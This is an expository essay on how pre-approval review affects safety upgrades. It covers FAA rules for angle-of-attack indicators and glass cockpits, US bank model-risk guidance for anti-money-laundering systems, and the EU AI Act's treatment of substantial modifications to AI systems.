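Airlines could buy an angle-of-attack indicator for the 737 MAX as an optional extra, and most didn't. Many owners of small aircraft could have used a similar indicator, but the FAA's approval process made it expensive. In a 2014 announcement, reproduced in AEA's *FAA Publishes Policy Accepting ASTM Standard for Supplemental Angle of Attack Indicators*, the FAA acknowledged that the effort and cost of getting approval to install the indicators had limited their use. Like the FDA officials' account of abandoned COVID-19 tests, this is stronger evidence because it comes from the regulator.

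### What the indicator shows

A wing stalls when its angle of attack passes a critical value, whatever the aircraft's speed or weight. Most small aircraft don't display that angle, so pilots judge their margin mainly from airspeed. But the speed at which the wing stalls rises in a turn, because the wings have to produce more lift. In a level turn with a bank angle of φ, the usual stall speed is multiplied by

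1 / √(cos φ)

An aircraft that stalls at 50 knots with its wings level stalls at about 59 knots in a 45-degree bank. A pilot who overshoots the turn towards the runway and banks more steeply to correct can therefore stall at a speed that was safe a moment earlier, with too little height to recover.

Most small aircraft have a stall-warning horn. *Angle of Attack Equipment in General Aviation Operations* explains that the horn works like a switch and is silent until a stall is close. An angle-of-attack indicator continuously shows how much margin remains before a stall, so the pilot can lower the nose or ease the turn before the horn sounds.

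The FAA promoted the indicators because of a review of fatal accidents from 2001 to 2010 in general aviation, which is nearly all flying outside the airlines and the military. According to AOPA, a pilots' association that helped lead the review, loss of control was a cause of 40% of the accidents. Air & Space's *This Little Device Could Save Pilots’ Lives* reports that the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, has put the share at 46%.

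The FAA's *Installation, Training, and Use of Non-required/Supplemental Angle-of-Attack (AOA) Based Systems* (2014) reports more than 440 deaths a year in general aviation. If 40% of those involved loss of control, that is about 175 deaths a year. An AOA indicator that prevented one in ten of them would save about 18 lives a year, but only if every aircraft had one. It can't help a pilot who loses control for some reason other than a stall, or who isn't looking at it.

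### Why a cheap instrument became expensive

Home-built aircraft in the United States fly under experimental certificates, and their owners can fit instruments the FAA has never approved. The owner of an aircraft built under a type certificate doesn't have that freedom. Before the FAA changed its policy, a new instrument for such an aircraft generally needed one approval for the product and another, called a supplemental type certificate, for installing it.

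These approvals cost about the same however many instruments the company sells. AIN's *Is certification really necessary?* (2011) describes Levil's $795 motion sensor, which pilots used with an iPad. Certifying a backup cockpit instrument built around the same sensor was going to cost $1 million. If the manufacturer sold 1,000 of them, certification would add $1,000 to the cost of each, more than the price of the sensor.

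Angle-of-attack indicators cost much more with certification than without it. In the Congressional Record's *Small Airplane Revitalization Act of 2013* (2013), Representative Petri said that buying and installing one cost about $5,000 in a certified aircraft and about $800 for the same equipment in an experimental one. In Avionics Today's *FAA Alters Angle of Attack for Crash Prevention* (2014), Greg Bowles of the General Aviation Manufacturers Association put the price at about $500 without certification paperwork and $5,000 or more with it. Both men were arguing for reform, and neither broke down his figures.

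Published prices for another instrument, the Garmin G5, suggest a smaller gap. The G5 is an electronic display that shows whether the aircraft is level. In April 2016, General Aviation News (2016) listed it at $1,199 for experimental aircraft, plus $150 for a backup battery. Three months later, according to General Aviation News, Garmin announced a version for certified aircraft at $2,149, including the battery, an installation kit and the supplemental type certificate. The certified version cost about 60% more than the experimental one with a battery, and AVweb's *Garmin Announces STC For Its Experimental G5 Flight Instrument* notes that, unlike the experimental one, it couldn't connect to an autopilot. A Garmin dealer also had to install it, with labour charged separately, whereas Petri's $5,000 included installation.

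The Flight Safety Foundation described pilots who did without the latest equipment or carried uncertified handheld devices, which can distract them and add to their workload. Handheld devices let customers avoid the approval process because they aren't changes to the aircraft, but the same information would be easier to use on the instrument panel.

### Equipment that can fail safely

The FAA simplified approval of the indicators in February 2014 with the memo *Approval of Non-Required Angle of Attack (AoA) Indicator Systems* (Hempe and Seipel, 2014). A manufacturer could now write to the agency's Chicago office and certify that its indicator met an industry standard and that the company had a suitable quality system. The FAA could approve the product based on that statement, without inspecting the factory.

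In return, the indicator had to be separate from the aircraft's required instruments. It could draw power from the aircraft but could not connect to the stall warning or the system that measures airspeed. It needed a label saying it was not to be used as a primary instrument, and pilots could not use it to justify slower approaches or shorter landings. Manufacturers responded quickly, with four new indicators appearing at the Oshkosh air show that July, according to the General Aviation Joint Steering Committee's *Angle of Attack Indicator Update* (2017).

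Two years later the FAA extended the approach to other products. Its *Approval of Non-Required Safety Enhancing Equipment (NORSEE)* (2016) covers equipment that is meant to improve safety in small aeroplanes and helicopters but that no regulation requires. Examples include traffic and terrain warnings, carbon monoxide detectors, fire extinguishers and stronger seats or other crash protection. It excludes airliners.

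A product qualifies for the simplified route only if its failure would have no more than a minor effect on safety. The manufacturer has to assume that the product will fail, however unlikely that is, and consider misleading readings as well as a blank screen. A carbon monoxide detector that stops working leaves the pilot in roughly the same position as having no detector, but an autopilot that moves the controls could put the aircraft into a dive if it failed. The policy lists autopilots as possible candidates, but the FAA later decided that some complex ones needed a supplemental type certificate.

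This condition keeps the harm from a bad change (B in the break-even model) small, so even a modest safety benefit makes a long review a mistake. The condition limits harm less if pilots come to depend on the equipment. A pilot who trusts a traffic display may look out of the window less, and if the display then fails, they are worse off than if they had never bought it.

FAA approval under this policy covers the device itself, not its installation, which may be easy in one aircraft and difficult in another. A mechanic can often treat the installation as a minor alteration. But if it requires a major change to the aircraft, such as cutting into an important part of the structure, the owner needs a separate approval for that work. The policy therefore removes much of the manufacturer's burden, but not the burden on owners whose aircraft need major changes.

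### A dozen approvals in three years

By the end of February 2019 the FAA had approved about a dozen products under the 2016 policy, according to *Performance-Based Aircraft Certification Takes Off!* (2019), an issue of the agency's magazine, FAA Safety Briefing. The products ranged from USB chargers and iPad mounts to a small display that combined angle of attack with other flight information. About six more applications were in progress at any time. One engineer ran the programme part-time and spent much of that time helping applicants, about half of whom had never dealt with the FAA.

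Both manufacturers in the review were pleased. Rosen, which makes sun visors, got its first approval in six weeks, while a supplemental type certificate usually took it 18 to 24 months. AeroVonics, which made the small display, estimated that bringing it to market cost about 90% less than by the traditional route, but couldn't claim a similar saving in time. Rosen didn't yet know whether it would cut its prices.

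This is good evidence that the old process was slower and more expensive than simple products needed, but weaker evidence that it had been holding back many important safety devices, since a sun visor or a USB charger will rarely prevent a crash. A dozen approvals could still put equipment in thousands of aircraft, but the review includes no sales figures and no estimate of how many accidents the products had prevented, although the 2016 policy had recommended a database to track how many units manufacturers shipped and what users reported.

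### New rules for new aircraft

The U.S. Congress sought broader reform in a 2013 law that gave the FAA until 15 December 2015 to rewrite part 23, its design rules for small aeroplanes, and make safety improvements easier to approve. The FAA published *Revision of Airworthiness Standards for Normal, Utility, Acrobatic, and Commuter Category Airplanes* (2016) a year after that deadline, and the new rules took effect in August 2017.

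The old rules specified in detail how to design an aircraft, while the new ones specify the result the design has to achieve. Manufacturers can usually show compliance by following an industry standard that the FAA accepts. A company with a new kind of instrument is therefore less likely to need an exemption from a rule written for older technology. Novel designs still get individual attention, and FAA (2025) warns that the accepted standards may need changes to suit such designs.

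A Garmin executive told FAA Safety Briefing that customers had "benefitted tremendously" from the rewrite and gave the G5 as an example. But Garmin had announced the certified G5 five months before the FAA issued the final rule. The rule itself therefore can't explain the product, though the industry standards that companies and the FAA were developing at the time may have helped.

The FAA has gone further for light-sport aircraft, a category it created in 2004. Manufacturers declare that each aircraft meets industry standards accepted by the FAA, instead of obtaining a type certificate. In July 2025 the agency finalised the MOSAIC rule, which opens the category to larger and faster aircraft with up to four seats. Manufacturers of these aircraft should be able to adopt new safety equipment more easily. However, neither MOSAIC nor the part 23 rewrite updates the equipment in existing aircraft.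 In 2013 the average small aeroplane in the United States was 40 years old, and annual production was less than 2% of the fleet, so the policies on adding equipment to existing aircraft matter more for now.

### Do pilots fly better with the indicators?

An FAA official quoted by Air & Space called the indicators "the biggest win for us so far" in preventing loss of control. But Kugler (2015), in *Enhancing General Aviation Aircraft Safety With Supplemental Angle Of*, analysed 1,616 approaches and found that the indicators had no significant effect on whether pilots flew a stable approach, meaning one with steady, correct speed and height. The pilots had no formal training with the indicators, which could have hidden a benefit.

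The General Aviation Joint Steering Committee describes two other studies. The University of North Dakota found that pilots with indicators lowered the nose about 0.7 degrees more in the turn towards the runway, which should leave a larger margin before a stall. A study by a group of universities found that approaches were more stable when pilots had more information and training about angle of attack. But the indicators didn't help in simulated engine failures. At one university, pilots who had the display but no training flew less stable approaches in that exercise than the other groups.

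None of these studies shows whether the indicators prevent deaths, and a direct test would be difficult. General aviation has about one fatal accident per 100,000 flying hours, according to AVweb's *What AoA Indicators Don't Do That They Should*. At that rate, 10,000 aircraft without indicators, each flying 100 hours a year, would have about 100 fatal accidents in ten years, about 40 of them from loss of control. If indicators prevented a quarter of those 40, a similar group with indicators would have about 30. Chance alone could easily produce a difference of that size.

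### Electronic displays and fatal accidents

Researchers have better accident data on a larger change to small aircraft, the replacement of cockpit dials with computer screens. Manufacturers began making this change in the early 2000s, and by 2006 more than 90% of new piston-engined light aeroplanes had these "glass cockpits". The screens can show maps, terrain and weather alongside the basic flight instruments. The NTSB studied whether they made flying safer.

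The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2010) summarises the study, which compared single-engine aircraft with and without the screens. All were built from 2002 to 2006, and both groups had the same makes and models, so that differences in age and design would not distort the result. AeroSafety World's *No Measurable Improvement* (2010) reports that the aircraft had 266 accidents between 2002 and 2008, 62 of them fatal. The fatal accident rates in this table come from Trescott's *NTSB Glass Cockpit Safety Study Concludes Pilots Need More Training*.

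| | Conventional dials | Glass cockpit |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft in the study | 2,848 | 5,516 |
| Fatal accidents per 100,000 hours | 0.43 | 1.03 |
| Share of accidents that were collisions with terrain | 8% | 16% |
| Typical use | More instruction, shorter flights | Longer trips, more flying in cloud |

The aircraft with glass cockpits had proportionately fewer accidents in total than conventional aircraft, but their fatal accident rate was more than twice as high. The lower total is doubtful evidence of a safety benefit, because conventional aircraft flew more hours each and so had more opportunities for accidents. AeroSafety World reports that the two groups had about the same total accident rate per hour in 2006 and 2007 combined. The NTSB concluded that glass cockpits had not produced the expected improvement in safety.

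The two groups of aircraft made different kinds of trip, so the result doesn't show that glass cockpits cause fatal accidents. Student pilots have many minor accidents while taking off and landing at low speed. Pilots on long trips are more likely to meet bad weather, and crashes in cloud are more often fatal. Suppose the fatal accident rate is 0.2 per 100,000 hours for instruction and 1.2 for long trips, whatever instruments the aircraft has. If glass-cockpit aircraft spend 80% of their hours on long trips and conventional aircraft spend 25%, with the rest on instruction, their overall rates will be 1.0 and 0.45. These invented figures reproduce almost the whole gap, even though the screens have no effect in this example.

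The NTSB's data don't fit that explanation perfectly. Both groups had equally low fatal accident rates during instruction, but glass-cockpit aircraft had a higher rate on personal and business flights, and in both clear weather and cloud. But these comparisons divide a small number of fatal accidents into even smaller groups, and "personal flight" covers both a short flight on a sunny afternoon and a long trip at night.

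The pilots who had accidents in glass-cockpit aircraft were older, were better qualified and had flown more hours than those who had accidents in conventional aircraft, which makes the higher fatal accident rate in glass-cockpit aircraft more worrying. But the records didn't separate a pilot's hours in a model of aircraft by cockpit type, so some of these pilots may have been new to glass cockpits.

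Another possibility, which Jens Hennig of the manufacturers' association suggested at an NTSB forum, is that pilots use the extra information to attempt more difficult trips, which offsets the safety benefit (Hennig 2012, *Introduction of Integrated Cockpit Avionics In Light General Aviation Airplanes*). The equipment causes the extra risk if a pilot sets off because of a weather display on a night when they would otherwise have stayed at home, but not if people buy glass cockpits for long trips they would have made anyway. The NTSB's comparison can't separate these two cases.

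Hennig also showed that the rate of accidents in which pilots flew a working aircraft into the ground fell from 0.23 per 100,000 hours in 2001 to 0.08 in 2010, as terrain displays spread. Investigators had finished only 66% of the 2010 cases, so the 2010 rate may be too low. The trend covers all of general aviation and could have other causes. It is also hard to reconcile with the NTSB's finding that terrain collisions made up a larger share of accidents in glass-cockpit aircraft. Flying's *Glass Cockpits Provide No Safety Benefit, Study Says* reports that a later AOPA study of about 20,000 aircraft also found no overall safety improvement from advanced cockpits.

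The NTSB study covered only screens that manufacturers had installed in new aircraft, usually in place of the main instruments. An added angle-of-attack indicator leaves those instruments unchanged, and a 2007 accident in Luna, New Mexico, shows why the FAA required this. The pilot of a glass-cockpit aircraft lost the airspeed, altitude and rate-of-climb readings together because an air-pressure tube was blocked. In a conventional cockpit, the blockage would have disabled only the airspeed dial. The screen displayed a message that a computer had failed, with no reason. An indicator that meets the FAA's 2014 conditions can't cause that kind of failure, because it has no connection to the airspeed system.

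But separation doesn't ensure that pilots know how to use the equipment. The NTSB wanted the FAA to require pilots to train on the particular screens they fly with, since knowledge of one system may not carry over to another. For angle-of-attack indicators, the FAA's 2014 notice only recommended that pilots read the manufacturer's instructions and that flight schools develop lessons.

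## Updating money-laundering detection systems in banks

A US bank that wants to change its money-laundering detection software usually waits for its own staff or hired consultants to check the change, whereas the owner of a small aircraft may need the FAA's approval for a new instrument. From 2011 to 2026, these checks followed non-binding guidance from bank regulators. Bankers still blamed the guidance for delaying improvements and stopping some of them.

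### How a bank looks for laundered money

The Bank Secrecy Act requires US banks to report suspicious activity to the government. To find it, they use software that compares transactions with a set of rules, called scenarios. One scenario might flag a customer who makes several cash deposits of just under $10,000 in a week, because banks must report cash deposits above that amount and criminals try to stay below it. The software produces an alert, and an investigator decides whether to file a suspicious activity report. Often the investigator finds an innocent explanation. Other tools compare names with lists of people and organisations under US sanctions, or score customers by risk.

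Launderers change their methods to avoid being caught, so banks' detection scenarios go out of date. The Bank Policy Institute (2021), which represents large banks, contrasted this with capital regulations, which don't change from week to week. The American Bankers Association (2021) said banks may need to adjust their sanctions screening as often as daily.

Delay reduces a fix's benefit more when the fix is useful only for a short time. Suppose launderers use a new method for 180 days before moving on, and a new detection scenario would catch one of their transactions a day. The bank would catch 180 transactions if it started using the scenario at once, about 60 if it spent four months checking it first, and none if the check took six months. By contrast, a new valve for an infusion pump would still be useful if it arrived six months late.

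Changes can also make detection worse. Raising an alert threshold to reduce false alarms may cause a bank to miss real laundering, while lowering it too far may give investigators more alerts than they can review properly. A mistake in a data feed could leave a whole branch unmonitored. A bank can reverse these changes far more easily than a surgeon can replace a defibrillator lead, but only if somebody notices the mistake.

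### Guidance that worked like a rule

In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, known as SR 11-7. It was mainly about the mathematical models banks use to decide whom to lend to, what their investments are worth and how much capital they need, rather than money-laundering detection systems. A faulty model can lose a bank a lot of money. The agencies asked banks to document and test their models and to subject them to "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people who understood the model, had some independence from its developers and had enough influence to get it changed.

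Validation had three main parts. For a model that predicts loan defaults, validators would examine whether the design and data made sense, monitor whether the model was working as intended, and compare its predictions with what happened. If the model predicted that 2% of a group of borrowers would default and 6% did, the bank would know something was wrong.

SR 11-7 was guidance, but it told "all banks" to make their policies consistent with its "supervisory expectations". *Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve System* (2019), a legal opinion from GAO, Congress's audit agency, accepted that SR 11-7 was not binding but concluded that it was still a rule under the Congressional Review Act, partly because it substantially affected how banks ran their business. The Act requires agencies to send new rules to Congress before they take effect, and the Federal Reserve had never sent SR 11-7.

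Examiners can influence a bank without a binding rule. The Federal Reserve keeps full-time examiners at the largest banks, and a bank that departs from published guidance may have to persuade them that its own approach is sound. Some members of the Bank Policy Institute reported that examiners had directed them to apply SR 11-7 to their money-laundering tools "to the letter".

The American Bankers Association described a bank whose monitoring system had about 60 rules. Together the rules counted as one model, but examiners expected the bank to validate each rule separately. At another bank, examiners classed sanctions screening as a model but not the program for scoring customers' risk. This seems backwards, since a risk score is an estimate and sanctions screening mostly compares names with a list.

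Banks may also have been stricter than examiners required, much as some device makers wrongly believed that security patches needed FDA review. The association blamed consultants and banks' own model-risk teams, as well as examiners, for treating simple rules as models.

### Outcomes that banks rarely see

A bank that reports a suspicious customer seldom learns whether it was right, whereas a lender eventually learns which borrowers defaulted. The Bank Policy Institute explained that law enforcement agencies generally don't tell banks whether a report was useful. Reports are also confidential, which makes it hard for banks to compare their decisions. Counting the reports that follow from alerts is only a rough substitute for this feedback, because an investigator sometimes files a report for a reason unrelated to the alert.

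Missed laundering is even harder to measure, because the bank has to review transactions that the software didn't flag. Suppose one in 10,000 of these involves laundering. The bank would have to review about 30,000 to have a 95% chance of including at least one case. At ten minutes each, the review would take 5,000 hours, and the investigators might still fail to recognise the laundering.

Banks can review fewer transactions by sampling only those just below an alert threshold. If one in 100 of these is suspicious, reviewing about 300 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. This helps a bank decide whether the threshold is set correctly, but it is much less likely to reveal a new laundering method that none of the bank's detection scenarios covers.

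Validators can still catch serious faults by checking that a tool receives the right data, covers all the relevant transactions and uses the sanctions lists correctly. In the break-even model, the share of harmful changes that review catches (c) could therefore be high for missing data feeds and close to zero for poorly chosen thresholds. A short technical check before release would find many of the faults that validators can find, and a longer review could follow once there were results to examine.

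The Bank Policy Institute proposed something similar, letting banks start using a tool, perhaps as a pilot, and validate it later. This is easiest to justify when a new scenario runs alongside the existing ones, because the main risk is then too many extra alerts. Removing a scenario calls for more caution because it can open a gap in detection that nobody notices.

### What bankers reported

In April 2021, regulators issued a statement on how the SR 11-7 guidance applied to money-laundering detection systems (OCC, 2021). They emphasised that the guidance was flexible and let banks update these systems quickly in response to new threats. They also requested comments, citing reports of "substantial delays" in improving the systems and asking for specific examples.

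Several bankers told the American Bankers Association that they "purposely delay or forego" changes when they are unsure whether a change is large enough to need validation, partly because of pressure from supervisors. The association also reported that the guidance was an obstacle to new systems because boards sometimes thought the cost of following it outweighed the likely improvement. If these accounts are accurate, the guidance led banks to delay some changes and abandon others.

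A bank that replaced its whole system could wait longer, because examiners often required it to run the old and new systems side by side for six to twelve months or more. The old system keeps working during this period, and comparing the two can show what the new one misses. But the association suggested testing the new system on past transactions instead, which could provide much of the same information sooner.

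All of this is testimony from an interested party. The association didn't say how many bankers it had asked, and although the regulators wanted specific examples, it didn't date or describe any change that a bank had dropped. But it also reported that one regional bank said SR 11-7 had caused no delays, because the bank's validators could check new scenarios in an acceptable time. That suggests some of the waiting elsewhere came from having too few validators.

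Most small banks buy their detection software, and they told the association that getting the supplier to make more than minor changes was slow and expensive, if it was possible at all. Withdrawing the guidance wouldn't make suppliers respond faster.

The association said that none of the bankers had found a case in which the additional review detected a problem or improved risk management. These systems already went through compliance reviews and audits, so the claim is about the benefit of one more check, which can be small if it looks for the same faults as the earlier ones.

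But this evidence is weaker because outcomes are hard to measure. If a bank can't tell how much laundering its system misses, its staff can't tell whether validation has reduced that amount. They would probably remember a validator who found a missing data feed, so the claim is still some evidence. It would be more convincing if it came from the validators' records, or from someone who didn't have to do the extra paperwork.

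The association wrote that the SR 11-7 guidance had "worked well" for ten years and needed no changes. It asked mainly for examples of what counted as a model and which changes were large enough to need validation. The Bank Policy Institute agreed that the guidance could improve models used for credit, capital and liquidity. The two groups' complaint is more credible because it was narrower than a general objection to review.

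### Staff time and old scenarios

Members of the Bank Policy Institute said they had spent significant resources documenting whether their sanctions software would detect absurd misspellings such as "N0Rth K0Re@". Most real matches involve ordinary variations in a name, and the institute argued that staff could have spent the time investigating customers or analysing new threats. It didn't say how many hours the work took, or whether banks would have used them that way.

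Members also found it hard to switch off scenarios that had led to very few suspicious activity reports. They worried that any reduction in coverage would let some laundering through, even when another scenario covered the risk better. Their caution is understandable, because a bank can face legal penalties for laundering it fails to report. But every useless alert takes up an investigator's time, so keeping an old scenario can also cause the bank to miss laundering.

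The institute's argument that errors in these tools matter less is weaker. A mistake in calculating capital is probably more likely to damage a bank's finances, as the institute said, but most of the people harmed by money laundering are outside the bank, including victims of the frauds and other crimes that laundering makes profitable.

### The 2026 replacement

Regulators eventually went further than the American Bankers Association had asked, starting with small banks. FindKnowDo's *OCC Updates Exam Policies to Reduce Burdens for Community Banks* describes a bulletin that corrected misreadings of the guidance by confirming that these banks did not have to validate their models every year. Then, on 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation jointly issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, known at the Federal Reserve as SR 26-2,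 which replaced both SR 11-7 and the 2021 statement.

SR 26-2 asks banks to check each model in proportion to its risk, and regulators expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It says that banks will not face supervisory criticism for failing to follow it, though examiners can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

Under the new guidance, SR 26-2, a bank should generally validate a model before first using it, but exceptions are allowed, such as for an urgent business need. In those cases the bank should explain the model's limitations to the people concerned and consider restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. A new laundering method would seem to qualify as urgent, though SR 26-2 doesn't mention that example. The 2021 statement, which is no longer in force, was more explicit about updating money-laundering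 systems quickly.

The guidance also now defines a model more narrowly, covering only "complex" methods and excluding fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. Many ordinary scenarios should therefore fall outside the guidance, as the association had argued in 2021. If a bank replaced them with a statistical system that learns from past cases, the guidance would still apply to that system. Banks therefore have a small reason to keep simple rules even when a statistical system would catch more, much as the licensing rules encourage nuclear plants to make small upgrades. The incentive should be weaker for banks because they no longer face criticism just for departing from the guidance.

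Money-laundering models that do meet the definition may not get lighter treatment. SR 26-2 says models that help a bank meet regulatory requirements generally carry more risk than those that don't. It is too early to tell whether banks have started to update their systems faster.

### What happens when supervisors pay less attention

In *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (2020), the economists Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser found that banks take more risk when supervisors watch them less closely, which is a reason to be careful about relaxing supervision. They used records of how Federal Reserve supervisors spent their time. The five largest banks in each of the Federal Reserve's 12 districts received more attention than their size, complexity and risk would predict. A bank in its district's top five could therefore receive more attention than a very similar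 bank that ranked lower in a district with bigger competitors.

Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser compared top-ranked banks, which received more supervision, with matched banks that received less. The top-ranked banks had less risky loans, less volatile results and less sensitivity to downturns. They did not grow more slowly or earn lower profits, so the extra supervision seems to have reduced risk without an obvious cost to the banks.

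John Kandrac and Bernd Schlusche studied a sudden loss of supervision in 1983, when a regional office that oversaw savings institutions moved from Little Rock, Arkansas, to Dallas and many of its supervisory staff left rather than relocate. Savings institutions in the region then took more risk than those elsewhere, and more of them failed. The failures are harder to attribute to the move than the earlier risk-taking, because oil prices collapsed later in the decade and hurt Texas and its neighbours.

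Both studies measured how supervisors' attention affects risks such as bad loans, which a bank may take deliberately because they are profitable. A bank has less to gain from a faulty detection scenario. Neither study looked at money-laundering systems or at whether checking a model before release prevents mistakes. The studies are therefore a good argument against withdrawing examiners, but they give little reason to make a bank wait months before it switches on a new scenario.

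### AI tools outside the guidance

SR 26-2 excludes generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which can carry out tasks on its own. Regulators called both "novel and rapidly evolving". A bank that used such a system to summarise alerts for investigators, or to close alerts that looked harmless, would have to decide for itself which controls to apply. American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticised this exclusion for leaving bankers to sort out many of the concerns about AI on their own. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) said regulators planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI "in the near future".

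Examiners had started asking about banks' use of AI by June, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). State regulators supervise about 79% of US banks. Their umbrella group published questions and risk tiers for examiners in September (Pape, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, 2026). Later that month, a group of attorneys general urged Congress to control agentic AI more closely (Pape, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, 2026).

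Pressure for closer scrutiny grew in October. Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026) reported in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* that regulators were stepping up efforts to contain the risks of AI. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee demanded that regulators scrap recent limits on when examiners can criticise a bank, out of concern that the limits could prevent supervisors from keeping up with AI.

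The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) announced a framework for examiners on 4 November. "Super intelligence" is the agency's new name for AI in general, following an executive order. The framework, OCC (2026), bases the level of control on what could happen if a system fails, not on how sophisticated it is. A simple program that can start payments may therefore need more control than an advanced model that only drafts documents. SR 26-2, by contrast, excludes simple rules whatever they do.

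According to *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, a bank may reassess an AI system's risks after a material change and may adapt its validation to how often the system changes, including when an outside supplier updates the model continuously. A six-month comparison of old and new versions would make little sense for a model that the supplier updates every month.

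Morrison Foerster notes that the framework creates no new requirements or supervisory expectations for banks. SR 11-7 was not binding either, but some examiners applied it strictly. Banks will also have to decide which changes are material, and uncertainty about that led some bankers to postpone or drop updates under the old guidance.

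## What AI rules require before a model is changed

A bank that uses AI to sort money-laundering alerts often rents the underlying model from a developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic, which can change it at any time. At the end of 2026, no general AI law in force in the European Union or the United States requires the developer to get a regulator's permission first. Some rules require it to write a report before it releases certain changes, and several proposals would go further.

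Documenting a change takes staff time, but it delays a fix only if the developer must finish the document before release. A duty to notify a regulator adds little work or delay. Only an approval requirement legally obliges the developer to wait for someone outside the company before releasing a fix.

| Rule | Status at the end of 2026 | Change that triggers a duty | Must the developer wait? | Urgent fixes and rollbacks |
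|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | A "substantial modification" | Until a new assessment is finished, with no fixed period. Most stand-alone systems need no outside assessor | No general exemption, but changes planned in advance are exempt |
| EU code of practice, most powerful models | In use, voluntary | A change that undermines the developer's safety case | Until the developer has updated its own report | A pure safety fix should not trigger the duty |
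| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | California in force, New York from January 2027 | A new or "substantially modified" frontier model | No, if the report is ready on release day | No exemption |
| China's filing rules | In force | A new public service, some new functions, important model updates | Before launching a service or function. Reassessment follows an update | Providers must correct illegal output promptly |
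| Waiting period | Proposed | A model with much greater capabilities | 60 to 90 days before it helps improve later models | Outside the wait |
| Government testing before release | Proposed | A frontier release | Until the tests end or a deadline passes | Depends on whether a patch counts as a release |
| Government power to block | Proposed | A release, training run or internal use that poses an unacceptable risk | Only if the government blocks it | No stated exemption, but a safe fix would not meet the test |

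### What the EU counts as a substantial modification

The EU AI Act places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or forms part of a medical device. Before selling one, the provider (usually the developer) must complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as data quality, accuracy, human oversight and cybersecurity.

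Article 3(23) of the EU AI Act defines a substantial modification as a change made after a system is on the market that the first assessment did not foresee or plan. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the Act's requirements or alter its intended purpose. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after such a change, even if the modified system stays with the customer who already has it (European Commission, *Article 43*).

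Read literally, the AI Act's definition covers safety fixes as well as faults because it uses the word "affect." A repair that makes a hiring tool more accurate affects its compliance with the accuracy requirement, just as a fault would. But the concept comes from older EU product law, and the Commission's guide to that law is less strict. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) explains that the guide's test is whether a change creates a new hazard or raises the level of risk, and that companies can treat software updates as maintenance if they don't affect compliance. The Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for connected products, uses nearly the same definition as the AI Act, but its preamble exempts security updates that reduce risk and don't change the product's purpose. The AI Act has no equivalent sentence for safety fixes.

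Schnurr works through a hiring tool that a retailer has bought to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. If the retailer starts using it to decide promotions, feeds it attendance records and adds video analysis, the change is probably substantial. The other cases are harder:

- The retailer retrains the tool on the past year's applications, and its accuracy shifts slightly between demographic groups.
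- The retailer adjusts the scoring weights through a settings page that the vendor supplied, without touching the code.
- The vendor replaces the underlying general-purpose model with a newer version, which significantly changes the tool's accuracy.

Any of these could be a safety fix. For example, retraining is an obvious response to a tool that has become unfair to older applicants. Schnurr also lists "unlearning" (removing knowledge or abilities from a trained model) and changes to filters and safety thresholds as modifications that may alter a system's risks, and developers usually make these for safety. The Centre on Regulation in Europe published Schnurr's paper with support or input from members including Apple and Microsoft, which would benefit from a narrow definition, but the term is ambiguous. The Commission was still preparing its guidelines in June 2026, and Afdideh, Astaraki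 and colleagues (2026) still found the term ambiguous in *AEGIS* that October.

The definition also discourages customers from making repairs themselves, because a customer that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its legal provider and takes on the provider's duties. Yet the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, lets customers process sensitive personal data, where strictly necessary, to detect and correct bias. A retailer may therefore find bias but decide that waiting for the vendor to fix it is legally safer.

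### Who checks the change

For most stand-alone systems, the provider carries out the new assessment itself and doesn't need prior approval from an outside body. Article 43(2) sets this rule for seven of the eight listed areas, including employment, education and law enforcement. In the eighth, biometrics (such as face recognition), the provider needs an outside assessor unless it has fully applied recognised technical standards. AI in products that already need outside certification, such as many medical devices, goes through the product's usual process.

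A vendor fixing its hiring tool would therefore wait mainly for its own staff. If the fault wrongly rejects 20 people a week and the assessment takes six weeks, 120 people would be wrongly rejected in the meantime. The vendor can shorten the wait by hiring more testers, which a drug company waiting for Kuwait's approval can't do. The vendor also doesn't have to repeat every test, since the product guide lets companies reuse tests on aspects that the change hasn't affected. This is faster, but nobody independent checks the fix. The Commission can bring in outside assessors for the other seven areas later if self-assessment works badly.

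The Act has no general exemption for urgent fixes, and its duties can conflict. Article 20 requires a provider whose system breaks the rules to correct, withdraw, disable or recall it immediately. If the correction is itself a substantial modification, the provider can't release it until the assessment is done, so it may have to switch the system off first. Switching off a hiring tool is sensible because a person can read the applications, but it is more awkward to switch off software that warns nurses when a patient is deteriorating. Article 46 lets national authorities permit a system temporarily before its assessment is complete, for exceptional reasons such as protecting life and health, but the provider has to persuade the authority that its case qualifies.

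A rollback should be easier because the older version has already passed an assessment. But Article 43(4) doesn't mention rollbacks, and that reasoning doesn't apply if the older version no longer meets the requirements.

### Changes planned in advance

A provider can avoid a new assessment by describing future changes in the first one. Article 43(4) explicitly allows this for systems that continue to learn after sale, if the provider sets the changes in advance and records them in the technical documentation. Article 3(23) seems to extend the same treatment to other systems, because its definition of "substantial modification" excludes changes that the provider foresaw or planned.

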